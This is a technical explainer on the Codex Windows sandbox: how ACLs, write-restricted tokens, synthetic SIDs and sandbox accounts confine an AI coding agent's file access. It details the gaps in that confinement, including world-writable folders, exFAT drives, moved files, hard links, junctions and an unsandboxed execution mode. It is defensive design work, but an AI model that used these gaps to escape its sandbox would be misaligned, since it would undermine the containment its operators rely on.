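In the elevated mode, the account check uses a sandbox account, so the designers can choose that account's permissions. Since January 2026, Codex has granted permissions to a group that contains both sandbox accounts. A tool built this way can leave FILE_DELETE_CHILD out of the group's entry on the workspace and deny the group DELETE on `.git`. This protects `.git` even if Windows ignores the restricted SIDs for deletion.

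Suppose a rule makes the nested folder `docs\private` read-only while its parent, `docs`, stays writable. A command with DELETE on `docs` could rename it, and `private` would move with it. The files in `private` would keep their protection, but a command could then create a new `docs\private` with other contents. If programs rely on that path, the sandbox must also deny DELETE on `docs`.

### A writable folder inside a protected one

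Dana might want the agent to leave `docs` unchanged except for build output, which it writes to `docs\tmp`. That takes three rules: the workspace is writable, `docs` is read-only, and `docs\tmp` is writable again.

The unelevated mode accepts the first two rules together. If the third is present, Codex refuses to run the command. *codex-core* describes this behavior with almost the same example. The March change by viyatb-oai keeps this refusal in the elevated mode. On Linux, Codex supports a writable folder inside a blocked one.

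The order of ACL entries seems to allow this on Windows as well. An explicit allow entry on `docs\tmp` comes before the deny entry inherited from `docs`. For a file inside `tmp`, the allow entry comes from the parent and the deny entry from the grandparent, so the allow entry again comes first. The only reason *codex-core* gives for the refusal is that the unelevated mode can't reopen the inner folder "safely". One likely difficulty is that the result depends on every file in `tmp` having inherited its entries in the right order.

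Sandy supports such exceptions. It sorts the paths by depth and applies the rules from the outermost folder inward. When it reaches the writable folder, it removes the deny entries that the folder and its contents inherited from the sandbox's outer rule. Windows can therefore express the exception, but the tool has to edit more ACLs and undo more changes later.

Refusing causes the user little trouble by comparison. Dana gets an error and can send the build output to `C:\proj\tmp` instead. If Codex silently dropped one of the three rules, she would have either a build that fails for no obvious reason or a `docs` folder that the agent can change.

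### Files that commands may not read

Codex can also block reading. In the newer rule system, each path gets the value `read`, `write` or `deny`, and `deny` blocks both reading and writing. A rule for a more specific path overrides one for a broader path. If two rules are for the same path, `deny` overrides `write`, and `write` overrides `read`. Dana could use `deny` to keep the agent away from `.env` files, which often contain passwords and access keys.

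A deny entry for the synthetic SID can't block reads, because the restricted check doesn't apply to them. The entry has to name the account that runs the command, or one of that account's groups. In the unelevated mode, that account is Dana's, so the entry would also stop her editor from reading her `.env` files. In the elevated mode, the entry can name the sandbox accounts or their group.

In March 2026, both Windows modes of Codex rejected rules that block reading. According to its later documentation, these rules work on native Windows, but the unelevated mode still rejects some combinations of them. The elevated mode is therefore the better choice for users who need to keep files secret from the agent.

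Patterns raise the missing-file problem again. The rule `**/*.env` covers matching files at any depth, but Windows needs an entry on each actual file. Codex therefore searches for matches before the sandbox starts. The `glob_scan_max_depth` setting limits how deep it looks, and a higher value can slow startup. OpenAI's example uses a depth of 3. OpenAI also suggests listing the patterns `*.env`, `*/*.env` and `*/*/*.env` instead, which cover files up to two folders down.

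A monorepo, where many packages share one repository, can easily have a `.env` file deeper than that. A file Dana creates after the search may also stay readable until Codex searches again. An exact path avoids both problems for secrets in a fixed place, such as SSH keys in `~/.ssh`.

### Deny entries under AppContainer

According to Sandy's documentation, Windows ignores deny entries for the SID of an AppContainer. If a tool ran the agent in an AppContainer and denied its package SID write access to `.git`, the allow entry inherited from the workspace would still let the agent write there. Sandy's *Sandbox Modes* describes two techniques that replace the deny entry.

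The first is to reduce the allow entry. Sandy takes the rights the entry would grant and removes those that the user wants to deny:

`reducedMask = existingMask & ~denyOnlyBits`

For example, an entry might allow reading data (1), writing data (2), appending data (4) and executing (32), for a total of 39. Removing the two write rights subtracts 6 and leaves 33, so the agent can read and execute but not write. Sandy removes only the bits that belong solely to writing, because Windows' standard sets of read and write rights share some bits, such as the right to wait on a file, and removing those could break reading too.

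A reduced entry on `.git` isn't enough, because rights from several allow entries add up. The folder would still inherit the full entry from `C:\proj`, which would grant the missing write access. Sandy's second technique is therefore to mark the subfolder's ACL as protected, which stops it from inheriting entries.

Disabling inheritance on the subfolder also affects other users. If Dana later gives a colleague access to `C:\proj`, that permission won't reach the subfolder, whereas an ordinary deny entry would leave inheritance for other users intact. Disabling inheritance also doesn't stop the agent from renaming the subfolder, so the entry on the workspace must still leave out FILE_DELETE_CHILD.

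Sandy's documentation is inconsistent about whether users can rely on these techniques. *Sandbox Modes* presents them as the way AppContainer mode handles deny rules. The documentation's page on access control also explains them, but states that Sandy rejects deny rules in AppContainer mode and exits with code 128.

Evidence from Microsoft fits Sandy's claim about Windows but doesn't prove it. Microsoft (2026) noted in MXC's README in June that denied paths were "not yet supported on Windows". MXC's default method on Windows is a process container, which its documentation covers in the same guide as AppContainer. Microsoft doesn't explain the limit in the README, and ignored deny entries are only one possible cause.

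MXC accepts separate lists of read-only and writable paths. A tool could put `.git` on the first list and the workspace on the second, but the README doesn't specify which list takes priority when one path lies inside the other. This also matters for Codex's `mxc` setting, since Codex passes the user's permission profile to MXC, according to Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026).

CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) reports that Microsoft released MXC 1.0 on 7 October 2026, so the June note may be out of date. Developers who plan to use MXC should test the installed version in a scratch repository. A sandboxed command should fail when it tries to edit a hook, rename `.git` or create a missing `.agents` folder.

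## Applying the permission to a whole directory tree

To write throughout `C:\proj`, an agent needs an entry for its identity in the ACL of every file and subfolder there, because Windows checks only the ACL of the item a program opens. A sandbox tool edits just the top folder's ACL, and Windows copies the new entry down the tree. In a large repository, this can require hundreds of thousands of updates. Some files never receive the entry, and others keep it after they are moved out of the workspace.

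### Reading, merging and writing the list

A tool adds an entry with three calls to Windows:

1. `GetNamedSecurityInfo` reads the folder's current ACL.
2. `SetEntriesInAcl` merges the new entry into a copy of that list in memory.
3. `SetNamedSecurityInfo` writes the merged list back to the folder.

The tool has to merge the agent's entry into the folder's existing ACL because the last call replaces the whole ACL. If it wrote an ACL with only the agent's entry, it would delete the entries that someone had set on the folder for Dana or her colleagues. Even with merging, the tool overwrites any change that another program makes to the ACL between the read and the write.

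*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) shows this sequence in the source code of Microsoft's MXC, which uses it as a fallback when Windows offers no better mechanism. MXC grants read, write, execute and delete on writable folders, and read and execute on read-only ones. *ai-sandbox 0.1.3*, a small open-source library whose copyright notice names the Codex authors, has a very similar function. It builds an access control entry from the SID, the rights, the type of entry (here, allow) and a number that controls inheritance.

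That number is 3, the sum of two flags. Object inherit (1) passes the entry to files, and container inherit (2) passes it to subfolders. Microsoft's *ACE Inheritance Rules* gives the effect of each combination. For an allow entry on `C:\proj`, the results are:

| Flags | Files below | Subfolders below | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No entry | No entry | Create files directly in `C:\proj`, but not edit existing ones |
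| Object inherit | Entry applies | Entry is passed on but doesn't apply | Edit existing files at any depth, but not create files in subfolders |
| Container inherit | No entry | Entry applies and is passed on | Create files in any folder, but not edit existing ones |
| Both | Entry applies | Entry applies and is passed on | Create and edit files everywhere |

A coding agent needs the flags in the last row. A further flag stops the copying after one level, so the files and subfolders directly inside `C:\proj` get the entry, but nothing inside those subfolders does.

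### Why one change reaches every file

When a program creates a file, Windows copies the folder's inheritable entries into the file's ACL and marks them as inherited. After that, Windows doesn't use the folder's ACL to decide who can access the file. Raymond Chen explains why in Microsoft's *Inherited access control entries are captured when the child object is created* (2016). A file can be in several folders at once, and a program can open it by an ID number without giving a path. If Windows checked the folders above a file, it would have to choose among them, and the result could depend on how the program opened the file.

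Existing files therefore get a new entry only if something goes through the tree and rewrites their lists. The older function `SetFileSecurity` doesn't do this, but `SetNamedSecurityInfo` does, as Chen describes in Microsoft's *Why doesn’t RegSetKeySecurity propagate inheritable ACEs, but SetSecurityInfo does?* (2020). It replaces the inherited entries on each item and keeps those that someone set there directly. Inherited entries are marked, which distinguishes them from the direct ones.

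Chen identifies this rewriting as the slow step. Windows has to visit every file, but the rewriting takes little disk space because NTFS stores each distinct security descriptor once, in a table that all files share. Most files in a folder have identical permissions, so a whole repository may need only a few rows in that table.

### Counting the work for 200,000 files

Suppose `C:\proj` contains 200,000 files in 20,000 subfolders, as a project with many installed packages might. Of these 220,000 items, 10,000 make up the `.git` folder and its contents, and 5,000 make up `docs`. According to Microsoft's *Automatic Propagation of Inheritable ACEs*, the call applies the inheritance rules to every object below its target, which gives these counts:

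| Operation | Items to visit |
|---|---|
| First grant on `C:\proj` | 220,001 |
| Deny entry on `.git` | 10,000 |
| Same grant again, without checking first | 220,001 |
| Same grant again, if the tool finds the entry on the top folder and stops | 1 |
| New rule that makes `docs` read-only | 5,000 |
| New SID for the workspace | 220,001 |
| Read-only session under a SID that has no entries | 0 |

Without published timings, any figure for the delay is a guess. The first grant would take 22 seconds at a tenth of a millisecond per item, or nearly four minutes at one millisecond per item. Chen was answering readers who wondered, among other things, why Windows Explorer might take two minutes to change a folder's permissions.

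In Codex's elevated mode, the workspace needs entries for both the synthetic SID and the sandbox accounts. `SetEntriesInAcl` accepts several entries at once, so a tool can add them all in one pass. Two separate grants would take two passes and 440,002 visits.

Repeating a grant takes almost no work if the tool first checks whether the entry already exists. *ai-sandbox* has a function for this check, but it is a placeholder that always returns "true", and the function that adds the entry never calls it, so each grant rewrites the access control list. Trusting the top folder instead is risky because permissions further down can change in the meantime. In January 2026, OpenAI raised the version number of its Windows setup so that the setup would run again for existing users, after its developers had seen the permissions drift.

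A policy change takes more work when it requires changing the files' access control lists (ACLs). Codex's move to one SID per workspace in February 2026 required a new entry throughout each existing workspace. Switching a session to read-only requires no ACL changes, because Codex can start the commands with a SID that appears in none of the files' ACLs and leave the workspace's entry in place.

Wiesen thinks any custom sandbox flexible enough for agents will be slow to set up and have rules that take a lot of work to change, so the elevated mode was never meant to solve these problems. With Seatbelt on macOS, the work of setting up the sandbox or changing its rules doesn't grow with the number of files in the project.

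The elevated mode requires more work because its setup program also adds any missing read entries for the sandbox accounts to Dana's profile folder, `C:\Windows`, both Program Files folders and `C:\ProgramData`. These trees can be much larger than the workspace, so Codex handles them in the background and the user waits only for the rest of the setup.

A command may start before its account can read its working folder. OpenAI worked around this in December 2025 with the change *use a junction for the cwd while read ACLs are being applied*. Until the read permissions are in place, Codex uses a junction, a folder entry that redirects to another folder, as the command's working folder.

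### Folders that refuse inherited entries

Anyone with permission to change a folder's ACL can mark the folder as protected from inheritance. If `C:\proj\keys` is protected, it doesn't inherit a grant on `C:\proj`, so the agent can't write there even though the folder is inside the workspace. Dana may have wanted that, or she may have forgotten that she turned off inheritance two years ago, in which case she only sees the agent fail in one folder for no apparent reason.

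Windows can also set the mark itself. According to the documentation on automatic propagation, if the entries on an old file are in a non-standard order, Windows leaves them in that order and marks the list as protected, because sorting them might change who has access.

A tool could search the tree for protected folders and add an entry to each, but this would override a choice someone may have made on purpose. Windows also has a function that works on a whole tree, `TreeSetNamedSecurityInfo`. Sandy's *Internals & Access Control* describes using it for recursive grants. Microsoft documents two modes for the function. The "set" mode follows each item's inheritance settings, so it should leave protected folders unchanged. The "reset" mode removes the security information from everything in the tree, including any permissions Dana had set by hand, so no sandbox should use it on a real project.

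Files with no ACL, which anyone can use, are a rarer problem. When a grant reaches such a file, the file gets an ACL containing only inherited entries, and anyone those entries leave out loses access.

### Moved and copied files

A copy is a new file, so it inherits its entries from the folder it lands in. A move within one volume, such as drive C:, changes only where the file is listed. Chen writes in Microsoft's *Moving a file does not recalculate inherited permissions* (2006) that the inherited entries stay as they were. A move to another volume is really a copy followed by a deletion, so the file does pick up the new folder's entries. For a workspace on C: this means:

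| What Dana does | Can the agent write to the file afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Copies a file from her documents into `C:\proj` | Yes |
| Moves it there from a folder on C: | No |
| Moves it there from drive D: | Yes |
| Moves a file from `C:\proj` to her documents on C: | Still yes |

The last row is the dangerous one because the file has left the workspace but its ACL still has the agent's entry. Its new folder doesn't protect it either, since by default, when a program opens a file by its full path, Windows doesn't check the permissions of the folders in that path.

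A file moved out of the temporary folder can keep its entry for the generic SID that all projects share. If a build tool moves a script from there into `C:\shop`, commands from Dana's blog project may still be able to change it.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how moving an item affects its inherited permissions. According to the training page *Examine permissions when copying and moving files*, an item moved within a volume inherits permissions from its new parent. EXPTA's blog post *NTFS Inheritance Rule Change* (2009) attributes this behaviour to a new rule in Windows Vista, Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008. But Microsoft's support article *Inherited permissions are not automatically updated when you move folders*, which applies to the later Windows Server 2012 R2, describes moved items with "inherited" entries that their new parent doesn't have.

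The most likely explanation is that the file system does not change a file's ACL during a move, but some programs, such as Explorer, update it afterward. Chen warns that software built on top of the file system can complicate his rule. Build tools and agents mostly move files with direct calls to Windows, so a sandbox designer should assume that the old ACL entries remain after a move.

According to the support article, the next change to the ACL of the new parent, or of the item itself, updates the inherited entries. A full pass over `C:\proj` would therefore fix the permissions on a file that Dana had moved in. A tool that stops when it finds its entry on the top folder avoids 220,000 visits, but the agent still lacks permission on that file. Neither approach fixes a file that Dana moved out, because it is no longer in the tree that the tool processes.

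### Files and folders with more than one path

A hard link is a second name for the same file, possibly in another folder on the same volume. Some package managers save space by keeping one copy of each package in a central store and hard-linking its files into every project. The ACL belongs to the file, as Microsoft notes in its reference page for `CreateHardLink`, so a grant on `C:\proj` also gives the agent write access to the copy in the store. If the agent then edits a package file in one project, the change appears in every project that links to it.

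A path rule on macOS wouldn't prevent that edit either, since the agent makes it through a permitted path. With an ACL, though, the agent can also write to the file through its name in the store. A later change to the store's ACL can replace the file's inherited entries with those of the store, and the agent would then lose access to a file in its own workspace.

Designers should also test whether a sandboxed command can create a hard link in the workspace to a file outside it. If it can, the next full pass over the directory tree would add the workspace's access control entry to the outside file.

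Junctions and symbolic links work differently, because they redirect to an item that has its own ACL. Suppose `C:\proj\models` is a junction to `D:\models`. When the agent writes through it, Windows checks the permissions in `D:\models` and normally refuses the write. Dana then has to add `D:\models` as a writable root.

If a sandboxed command could replace a writable root with a junction to Dana's documents, the next setup might give the agent access to them. Codex resolves junctions and symbolic links before it edits permissions, according to the blog article *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026). A tool that does this must also check the resulting path against the folders the user approved, or it could still grant access to the junction's target. Its developers also need to know whether Windows follows such links when it copies access control entries down the tree. Microsoft's reference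 page for `SetNamedSecurityInfo` doesn't cover this, so they need to test it as well.

### The right to edit the list

Permission to write to a folder doesn't include permission to change its ACL. According to Microsoft's *SetNamedSecurityInfoA function (aclapi.h)*, the program that calls `SetNamedSecurityInfo` must own the folder or have WRITE_DAC, the right to change its ACL. This is rarely a problem in Dana's own projects, because she owns the files. But if an administrator or an installer created the folder, Dana may be able to edit every file in it and still be unable to give her agent access.

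A Codex user ran into this problem in August 2026, when the setup program stopped with the message `SetNamedSecurityInfoW failed: 5`, which means "access denied". An administrator identity owned one of the writable roots the user had added, and the setup program, running without administrator's rights at that point, couldn't change that root's ACL. *Codex Desktop for Windows*, a report on OpenAI's community forum that Codex wrote for the user, mainly describes a different fault, in which Windows wouldn't start the setup program from the folder where the Microsoft Store had installed it. The ACL error appeared once the user had worked around that fault.

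The report suggests removing the folder from the list if the agent doesn't need it, or repairing its ownership through the application it belongs to. An administrator could also take ownership by force, but that may disrupt other programs that use it.

Stopping with an error was the right response, even though it held up the user's work. *ai-sandbox* ignores the result of the same call and reports success. If the call failed while applying an allow entry, the user would later see the agent fail to write and not know why. Failing to apply a deny entry would be more serious, because the tool would treat `.git` as protected while the agent could still change it.

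### Granting too high in the tree

Because files and subfolders can inherit permissions, a careless choice of folder can give the agent access to far more than intended. If Dana starts her agent in `C:\`, an inheritable entry there can spread to every item on the drive that accepts inherited entries.

Microsoft had to deal with this in MXC. One of MXC's experimental methods runs the agent under a separate Windows account and asks Windows to share the user's folders with it. Windows applies each share to the whole tree below the folder. A comment in the source code, which Holmwood quotes, calls the effect "catastrophic" for drive roots and the main system folders. The developers tracked the problem as issue 330 and added a filter that drops requests to share any of these:

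- the root of any drive, from A: to Z:
- the Windows folder
- the folder that contains all user profiles, normally `C:\Users`
- the Program Files folders
- `C:\ProgramData`

The comment describes the filter as an emergency measure, to be deleted once Windows can handle such requests properly. The filter compares the text of paths without checking the disk, so it misses some other names for the same folders. It lets through `C:\PROGRA~1`, the old short form of `C:\Program Files`, as well as network paths and any junction or symbolic link that leads to a blocked folder. It also drops requests silently, so a user who asks for `C:\` gets no error from the filter, and the agent can't find its files.

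Holmwood examined the code in June 2026, four months before the release of MXC 1.0, so Microsoft may have replaced the filter since. Even if the filter worked perfectly, the list would leave out Dana's profile, `C:\Users\Dana`, which holds her SSH keys and browser data along with her projects.

Since April 2026, Codex's setup has granted access to the folders directly inside the user's profile instead of to the whole profile. It leaves out a fixed set of sensitive folders and any folder in the profile that the user's SSH configuration refers to. These exclusions apply to both reading and writing.

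## Folders that everyone may write to

Suppose the office scanner saves documents to `D:\scans` on Dana's machine, and Everyone has write access to that folder. Codex has never edited the folder's ACL, and no entry there names the synthetic SID. A sandboxed command can still write to the folder. In the account check, the entry for Everyone covers Dana. In the restricted check, the same entry allows the write because Everyone is one of the restricted SIDs.

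Even in a read-only session, a command can change any world-writable folder, as the developer iceweasel-oai acknowledges in *Commit graph*. This is because Codex uses a different synthetic SID for the session but keeps Everyone in the list.

The harm depends on what the folder holds. In `D:\scans`, a command could delete documents. If a folder contains a program that Dana starts later, a command could replace the program, and the replacement would run outside the sandbox with all of her rights.

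### Why Everyone is in the restricted list

Removing Everyone from the list would close the gap, but iceweasel-oai writes that the list "must include Everyone". He gives no reason there. The likely reason is that programs also write to desktops, pipes, devices and shared memory. A write-restricted token has to pass both checks on each of these, and by default none of them has an entry for a synthetic SID.

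The list needs the logon SID so that programs can use the desktop. According to *Commit graph*, iceweasel-oai limited the ACL on Codex's private desktop to the logon SID of the session that starts the command. Many programs, including some that never show a window, load Windows' user-interface library and connect to a desktop as they start. Creating a window there counts as writing. Without the logon SID in the list, Windows would refuse the connection, and these programs would stop with an initialization error.

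Codex had a similar problem with pipes, which pass the output of one program to another. Models often write commands that use pipes, and these commands failed in both sandbox modes until December 2025, when OpenAI gave the restricted token a default ACL. Windows applies a token's default ACL to new objects when the program creating them doesn't supply its own.

A default ACL helps only with objects that the command creates. Everyone is probably in the list because of objects that already exist, such as devices and the directories in which programs find each other's shared memory. Windows gives Everyone access to many of these because nearly every program needs them. A tool could instead add its synthetic SID to each object's ACL, as Codex does for the NUL device. But it would first have to find all the objects, and it would need administrator rights to change most of them.

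Other sandbox designers have faced the same problem. Chromium's documentation raises the question of how far a token can be restricted while the process still works properly. Restricted tokens date back to Windows 2000, where they were part of what Microsoft's *practical windows sandboxing part 1* calls "a somewhat failed sandboxing effort named SAFER".

### Everyone, Authenticated Users and Users

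Windows has two other groups that are nearly as broad as Everyone. Authenticated Users covers anyone logged in with an account other than the guest account. Users is a local group that normally includes all the machine's ordinary accounts. It rarely matters to people who use a shared folder which of the three groups has write access, but it can determine whether a sandbox blocks a write to that folder.

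The table applies when the folder has no entry for the sandbox's own identity and the groups have their usual members. The last row describes an exFAT drive, which has no permissions.

| Who may write | Write-restricted token | Sandbox account with an ordinary token | AppContainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Authenticated Users | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Users | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
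| Anyone, on an exFAT drive | Allowed | Allowed | Uncertain |

Both Codex modes use a write-restricted token, so the first column of results applies to Codex. The token's restricted list doesn't include Authenticated Users or Users, so an entry for either group satisfies only the account check.

A sandbox account without that token could write in many more places. On a standard installation, Authenticated Users may create folders at the top of drive C: and write in the folders that others create there. If Dana makes a folder called `C:\temp`, a plain sandbox account can normally write to it. In the elevated mode, commands already run under a separate account, but the restricted list still blocks writes that the account alone would allow.

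An AppContainer also has to pass an additional check, in which Windows counts only the container's package SID, its capability SIDs and a few groups made for application packages. Everyone is not among them, so a folder that grants write access only to Everyone remains closed to an AppContainer's writes. Since OpenAI decided against AppContainer, Codex has to deal with world-writable folders in some other way.

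### Drives that store no permissions

Many USB sticks and memory cards use exFAT because Windows, macOS and cameras can all read it. exFAT cannot store ACLs, so Windows has no entries to compare with the token and allows the write. If Dana's backup stick is plugged in while her agent works, a sandboxed command can change or delete the files on it.

A sandbox can't add entries to such a drive either. If Dana keeps a project on the stick, the agent can write to it without any setup, but Codex can't store a deny entry on `.git`. A developer would have to test what happens with an AppContainer.

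A tool can at least detect these drives by calling the Windows function `GetVolumeInformation`, which returns the `FILE_PERSISTENT_ACLS` flag if a volume stores and enforces ACLs. A well-designed tool would check the flag before it accepts a workspace and warn about any other connected drive that lacks it. Dana can unplug the stick while the agent works, or copy her files off it and reformat it as NTFS.

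### How Codex looks for open folders

When OpenAI invited users to try the first version in the discussion *Help test experimental Windows sandbox*, it said the biggest caveat was that the sandbox couldn't prevent commands from creating, changing or deleting files wherever Everyone could already write. The sandbox was unfinished in other ways too. It passed 37 of the 41 cases in OpenAI's early test script, and *Windows Sandbox Status* later listed 37 of 42.

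In November 2025, Codex began to scan for these folders and warn about them. The scan works roughly as follows:

1. Codex makes a list of places to check from the folder it is running in and from environment variables. One of these is PATH, the list of folders in which Windows looks for programs.
2. It skips some folders that produce too many results, including application data, the Installer folder and `C:\ProgramData`.
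3. It reads the ACL of each remaining folder and looks for an entry that allows Everyone to write.
4. It limits the whole scan to two seconds.

If checking a folder took one millisecond, which is only a guess, the scan would cover 2,000 folders in its two seconds, and a single project with many installed packages can have ten times as many. Skipping `C:\ProgramData` also leaves a significant gap, because installed programs keep data shared by all users there, and some of them set loose permissions on it.

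Codex at first could flag a folder that Everyone was only allowed to read, because it checked for any overlap with Windows' standard set of write rights. That set (1,179,926) shares two rights with the standard set of read rights (1,179,785). These are the rights to read the ACL and to wait on the file, which have a combined value of 1,179,648.

A fix on 19 November limited the test to rights that belong only to writing. *Elevated Sandbox 2*, a code change from December, lists them:

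| Right | Value |
|---|---|
| Write data | 2 |
| Append data | 4 |
| Write extended attributes | 16 |
| Write attributes | 256 |
| Total | 278 |

No bit in 278 appears in the standard read set, so the false alarms stopped. The total leaves out the rights to delete, change the ACL and take ownership, so a folder that gave Everyone one of those rights but none of the four in the table would not be flagged. Such a folder is probably rare.

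The scan also ignores entries that a folder passes down to its contents without applying them to itself. Such an entry lets everyone write to the files and subfolders below, and Codex finds those subfolders only if it checks them too.

A programming mistake weakened the scan further until January 2026. Windows separates the folders in PATH with semicolons, but Codex split the list at each backslash. If Dana's PATH was `C:\Tools\bin;C:\Python`, the old code produced `C:`, `Tools`, `bin;C:` and `Python`, none of which is a folder on her list. *fix(windows-sandbox): parse PATH list entries for audit roots* corrected this. PATH folders are among the most sensitive on the machine, because a command that can write to one can leave a program there for Dana to run by accident.

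### The warning and the advice

When the scan finds open folders, Codex warns the user that the sandbox can't protect those folders. Since *more world-writable warning improvements*, a change of 8 November 2025, the warning has listed up to three of the folders and given the number of others. The same change extended the scan and the warning to read-only sessions.

If the scan fails, for example because Codex can't read an ACL, Codex warns the user that it couldn't verify the protection, but lists no folders. Codex may not treat running out of time as a failure. If it doesn't, a scan that runs out of time would produce a shorter list or no warning at all, and the user couldn't tell that the scan was incomplete.

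The user can continue, or continue and turn off future warnings. In the code of 8 November, turning off the warnings also stopped Codex from scanning at startup and after a mode change. This mattered more once the scan also began to change permissions.

OpenAI advises users to review the folders in the warning, remove Everyone's write access where that is appropriate, and then restart Codex or run the sandbox setup again. Simply removing the access could lock out people who need the folder. In many cases Dana can give the same access to Authenticated Users instead. Her colleagues can still use `D:\scans` when they log in with their own accounts, but an entry for that group doesn't satisfy Codex's restricted check. Two commands make the change:

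`icacls "D:\scans" /grant "*S-1-5-11:(OI)(CI)M"`

`icacls "D:\scans" /remove:g "*S-1-1-0"`

The first command gives Authenticated Users the standard Modify permission on the folder and its contents, and the second removes the entries that allow Everyone access. The commands use SIDs because group names differ between language versions of Windows. If `D:\scans` inherits the entry for Everyone from a folder above it, Dana has to make the change there. Before removing the old entry, she should check whether a guest account or a device such as the scanner depends on it.

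This remedy wouldn't help with a tool that relies only on a separate Windows account, because that account belongs to Authenticated Users too.

### Deny entries on the folders that the scan finds

On 20 November 2025, two weeks after the first warning, iceweasel-oai added a protection that doesn't depend on the user. Codex now puts a deny entry for its own synthetic SIDs on each world-writable folder it finds. It always denies the SID for read-only sessions, and denies the SID for writable sessions if the folder is outside the workspace and the other writable roots.

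On `D:\scans`, the two checks then go like this:

| Entry, in order | Account check | Restricted check |
|---|---|---|
| Deny write to the synthetic SID | Skipped | Refuses the write |
| Allow write to Everyone | Grants the write | Not reached |

Dana's other programs and her colleagues keep their access, because their tokens don't contain the synthetic SID.

For a few days, Codex didn't add the deny entries if the user chose a sandbox mode through the `/approvals` menu. *consolidate world-writable-directories scanning* fixed this on 24 November by having one function run the scan and add the deny entries. The code for the deny entries was still there in January 2026, and the change history up to March doesn't show it being removed. But OpenAI's documentation of May 2026 still warns that the sandbox can't fully protect such folders, and the warning is justified because the deny entries leave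 several gaps.

**Files with their own permissions.** Windows reads the entries in an access control list in the order they are listed. The method works on `D:\scans` because the deny entry is at the top of the folder's list. If someone has set an entry directly on `D:\scans\index.db` that lets Everyone write, that entry comes before any deny entry the file inherits, and a sandboxed command can still write to the file. iceweasel-oai writes that the method works because Windows always checks deny entries before allow entries under a restricted token, but Microsoft's description of the access check contains no such rule.

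If an installer running with administrator rights created the world-writable folder, Dana often can't change its ACL, and neither can Codex when it runs as Dana.

Codex can add a deny entry to a folder where Everyone has full control. But full control includes the right to change the ACL, so a command could remove the entry and then write to the folder unless the entry also denies that right.

Each workspace has its own synthetic SID, so Codex has to add another deny entry when Dana opens a new project. A shared folder can collect many of these entries over time.

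If the condition in the code of 8 November stayed the same, Codex doesn't run the startup scan, which adds the deny entries, for users who turned off the warning. These users may have only wanted to stop seeing a message they had already read.

If Dana later adds `D:\scans` as a writable root, Codex has to remove the deny entry for the SID that the agent will use there. Otherwise, Windows will reach the deny entry before the new allow entry, and the agent's writes will fail.

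### What a scan at startup can establish

When the scan flags a folder, Dana knows that everyone could write to it at that moment, and she can repair it. The scan may miss other such folders because Codex spends only two seconds checking.

Permissions can also change after the scan. If Dana starts Codex and then installs a printer driver that creates a world-writable folder for updates, sandboxed commands can write to that folder for the rest of the session, unless something makes Codex scan again, such as a change of sandbox mode. There may also be a short gap in protection at startup, because Codex runs the scan in the background and a command could start before it finishes.

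Scanning before every command would shorten the exposure but could add up to two seconds to each command. A tool could instead register for Windows notifications of permission changes below a folder and rescan only when one arrives. This would work for folders the tool already knows about. Neither approach helps with a folder that the scan skips.

The scan is useful because it finds real problems with almost no burden on the user, but its protection is less reliable than the rest of the sandbox. Windows blocks writes to an ordinary folder because no entry allows them, whether or not Codex has found the folder. For a world-writable folder, the protection depends on Codex finding it first. A firm guarantee requires correcting the permissions or using a sandbox in which entries for Everyone don't grant write access.

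### When the command ran outside the sandbox

A write in an unexpected place can have a cause other than an access control entry for Everyone. In *Help test experimental Windows sandbox*, one user reports that Codex could write to `C:\temp\Test`, outside the workspace, even though the elevated sandbox was on.

The user first checked the folder's permissions. Ordinary users could write there through groups such as Authenticated Users, but not through Everyone, so a write using a write-restricted token should have failed. The user then had Codex run `whoami`, which prints the name of the current account. It printed the user's own login instead of the name of a sandbox account, so the command wasn't running in the sandbox.

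The cause was an experimental setting, `unified_exec`, which the user had turned on. It lets Codex keep a command running and exchange input and output with it. On Windows, this requires a lasting connection to a helper program that runs under the sandbox account. In March 2026, iceweasel-oai was still building that connection and noted that the sandbox didn't support `unified_exec` yet. After the user turned the setting off and restarted Codex, `whoami` printed the sandbox account's name, and Windows refused the write to `C:\temp\Test`.

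The refusal also supports the table above. If the folder did allow Authenticated Users to write, the sandbox account passed the account check, so only the restricted list could have stopped the write.

Dana can use the same test after she changes a setting or updates Codex. In the elevated mode, `whoami` should print `codexsandboxoffline` or `codexsandboxonline`. In the unelevated mode, it prints her own name whether or not the sandbox is working. There she can instead check that Everyone has no write access to her documents folder, then ask the agent to create a file in it. If the agent succeeds without asking for approval, and the folder isn't a writable root, the command probably ran outside the sandbox. If Windows refuses that write but allows one in `D:\scans`, the sandbox is working, and she should look for an entry for Everyone on `D:\scans`.

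## Effects on the user's other programs

NTFS permissions are stored on disk and visible to all of the user's other programs, unlike Seatbelt rules on macOS, which those programs cannot detect. Any program that can read a file's ACL may base its behavior on it. Other programs never read the ACL but still depend on its effects, such as a folder being private.

### Entries for a SID that nobody holds

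Wiesen considers Codex's changes to the disk mild because the access control entries it adds name a synthetic SID that only the sandbox uses. He is right about access itself. The token of Dana's editor doesn't contain that SID, so when the editor opens a file, Windows skips both the allow entry on the workspace and the deny entry on `.git`.

The argument doesn't apply to programs that read the ACL themselves, such as OpenSSH. OpenSSH is the standard program for logging in to remote machines, and Git can also use it to send commits. Before using a private key, it checks who has access to the key file. On Windows it accepts entries for the user, the administrators and the operating system, and rejects the key if anyone else can read it.

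Suppose Dana keeps a key for her web server at `C:\proj\deploy_key`. The file inherits the workspace's entry for the synthetic SID. OpenSSH can't detect that no account holds that SID, so it will probably reject the key, even though nobody new can read it. Dana can avoid this by keeping the key outside the workspace, which is also safer.

The access control entries can also affect backup software. NTFS keeps a change journal that backup programs can read, and it records changes to permissions as well as contents. After a first grant on a large project, a backup program may have to check 220,000 changed items, although no file has new contents. If the program also saves permissions, it copies the synthetic SID to the backup.

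In the unelevated mode, these effects are mostly limited to the workspace and the writable roots, because Codex needs no access control entries elsewhere except those it adds to world-writable folders.

### What a new account cannot read

The elevated mode needs many more entries. Codex's commands are supposed to be able to read whatever Dana can. In the unelevated mode they already can, because they run under her account. In the elevated mode they run as a different user, CodexSandboxOffline, and by default Windows doesn't let one user read another's profile folder. Much of what a developer uses is in that folder, such as a per-user Python installation, package caches and Git settings. Without read access to it, many ordinary commands would fail.

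Codex therefore adds read entries for its accounts to the profile and system folders. The change matters most for the profile because most system folders already let Authenticated Users read them.

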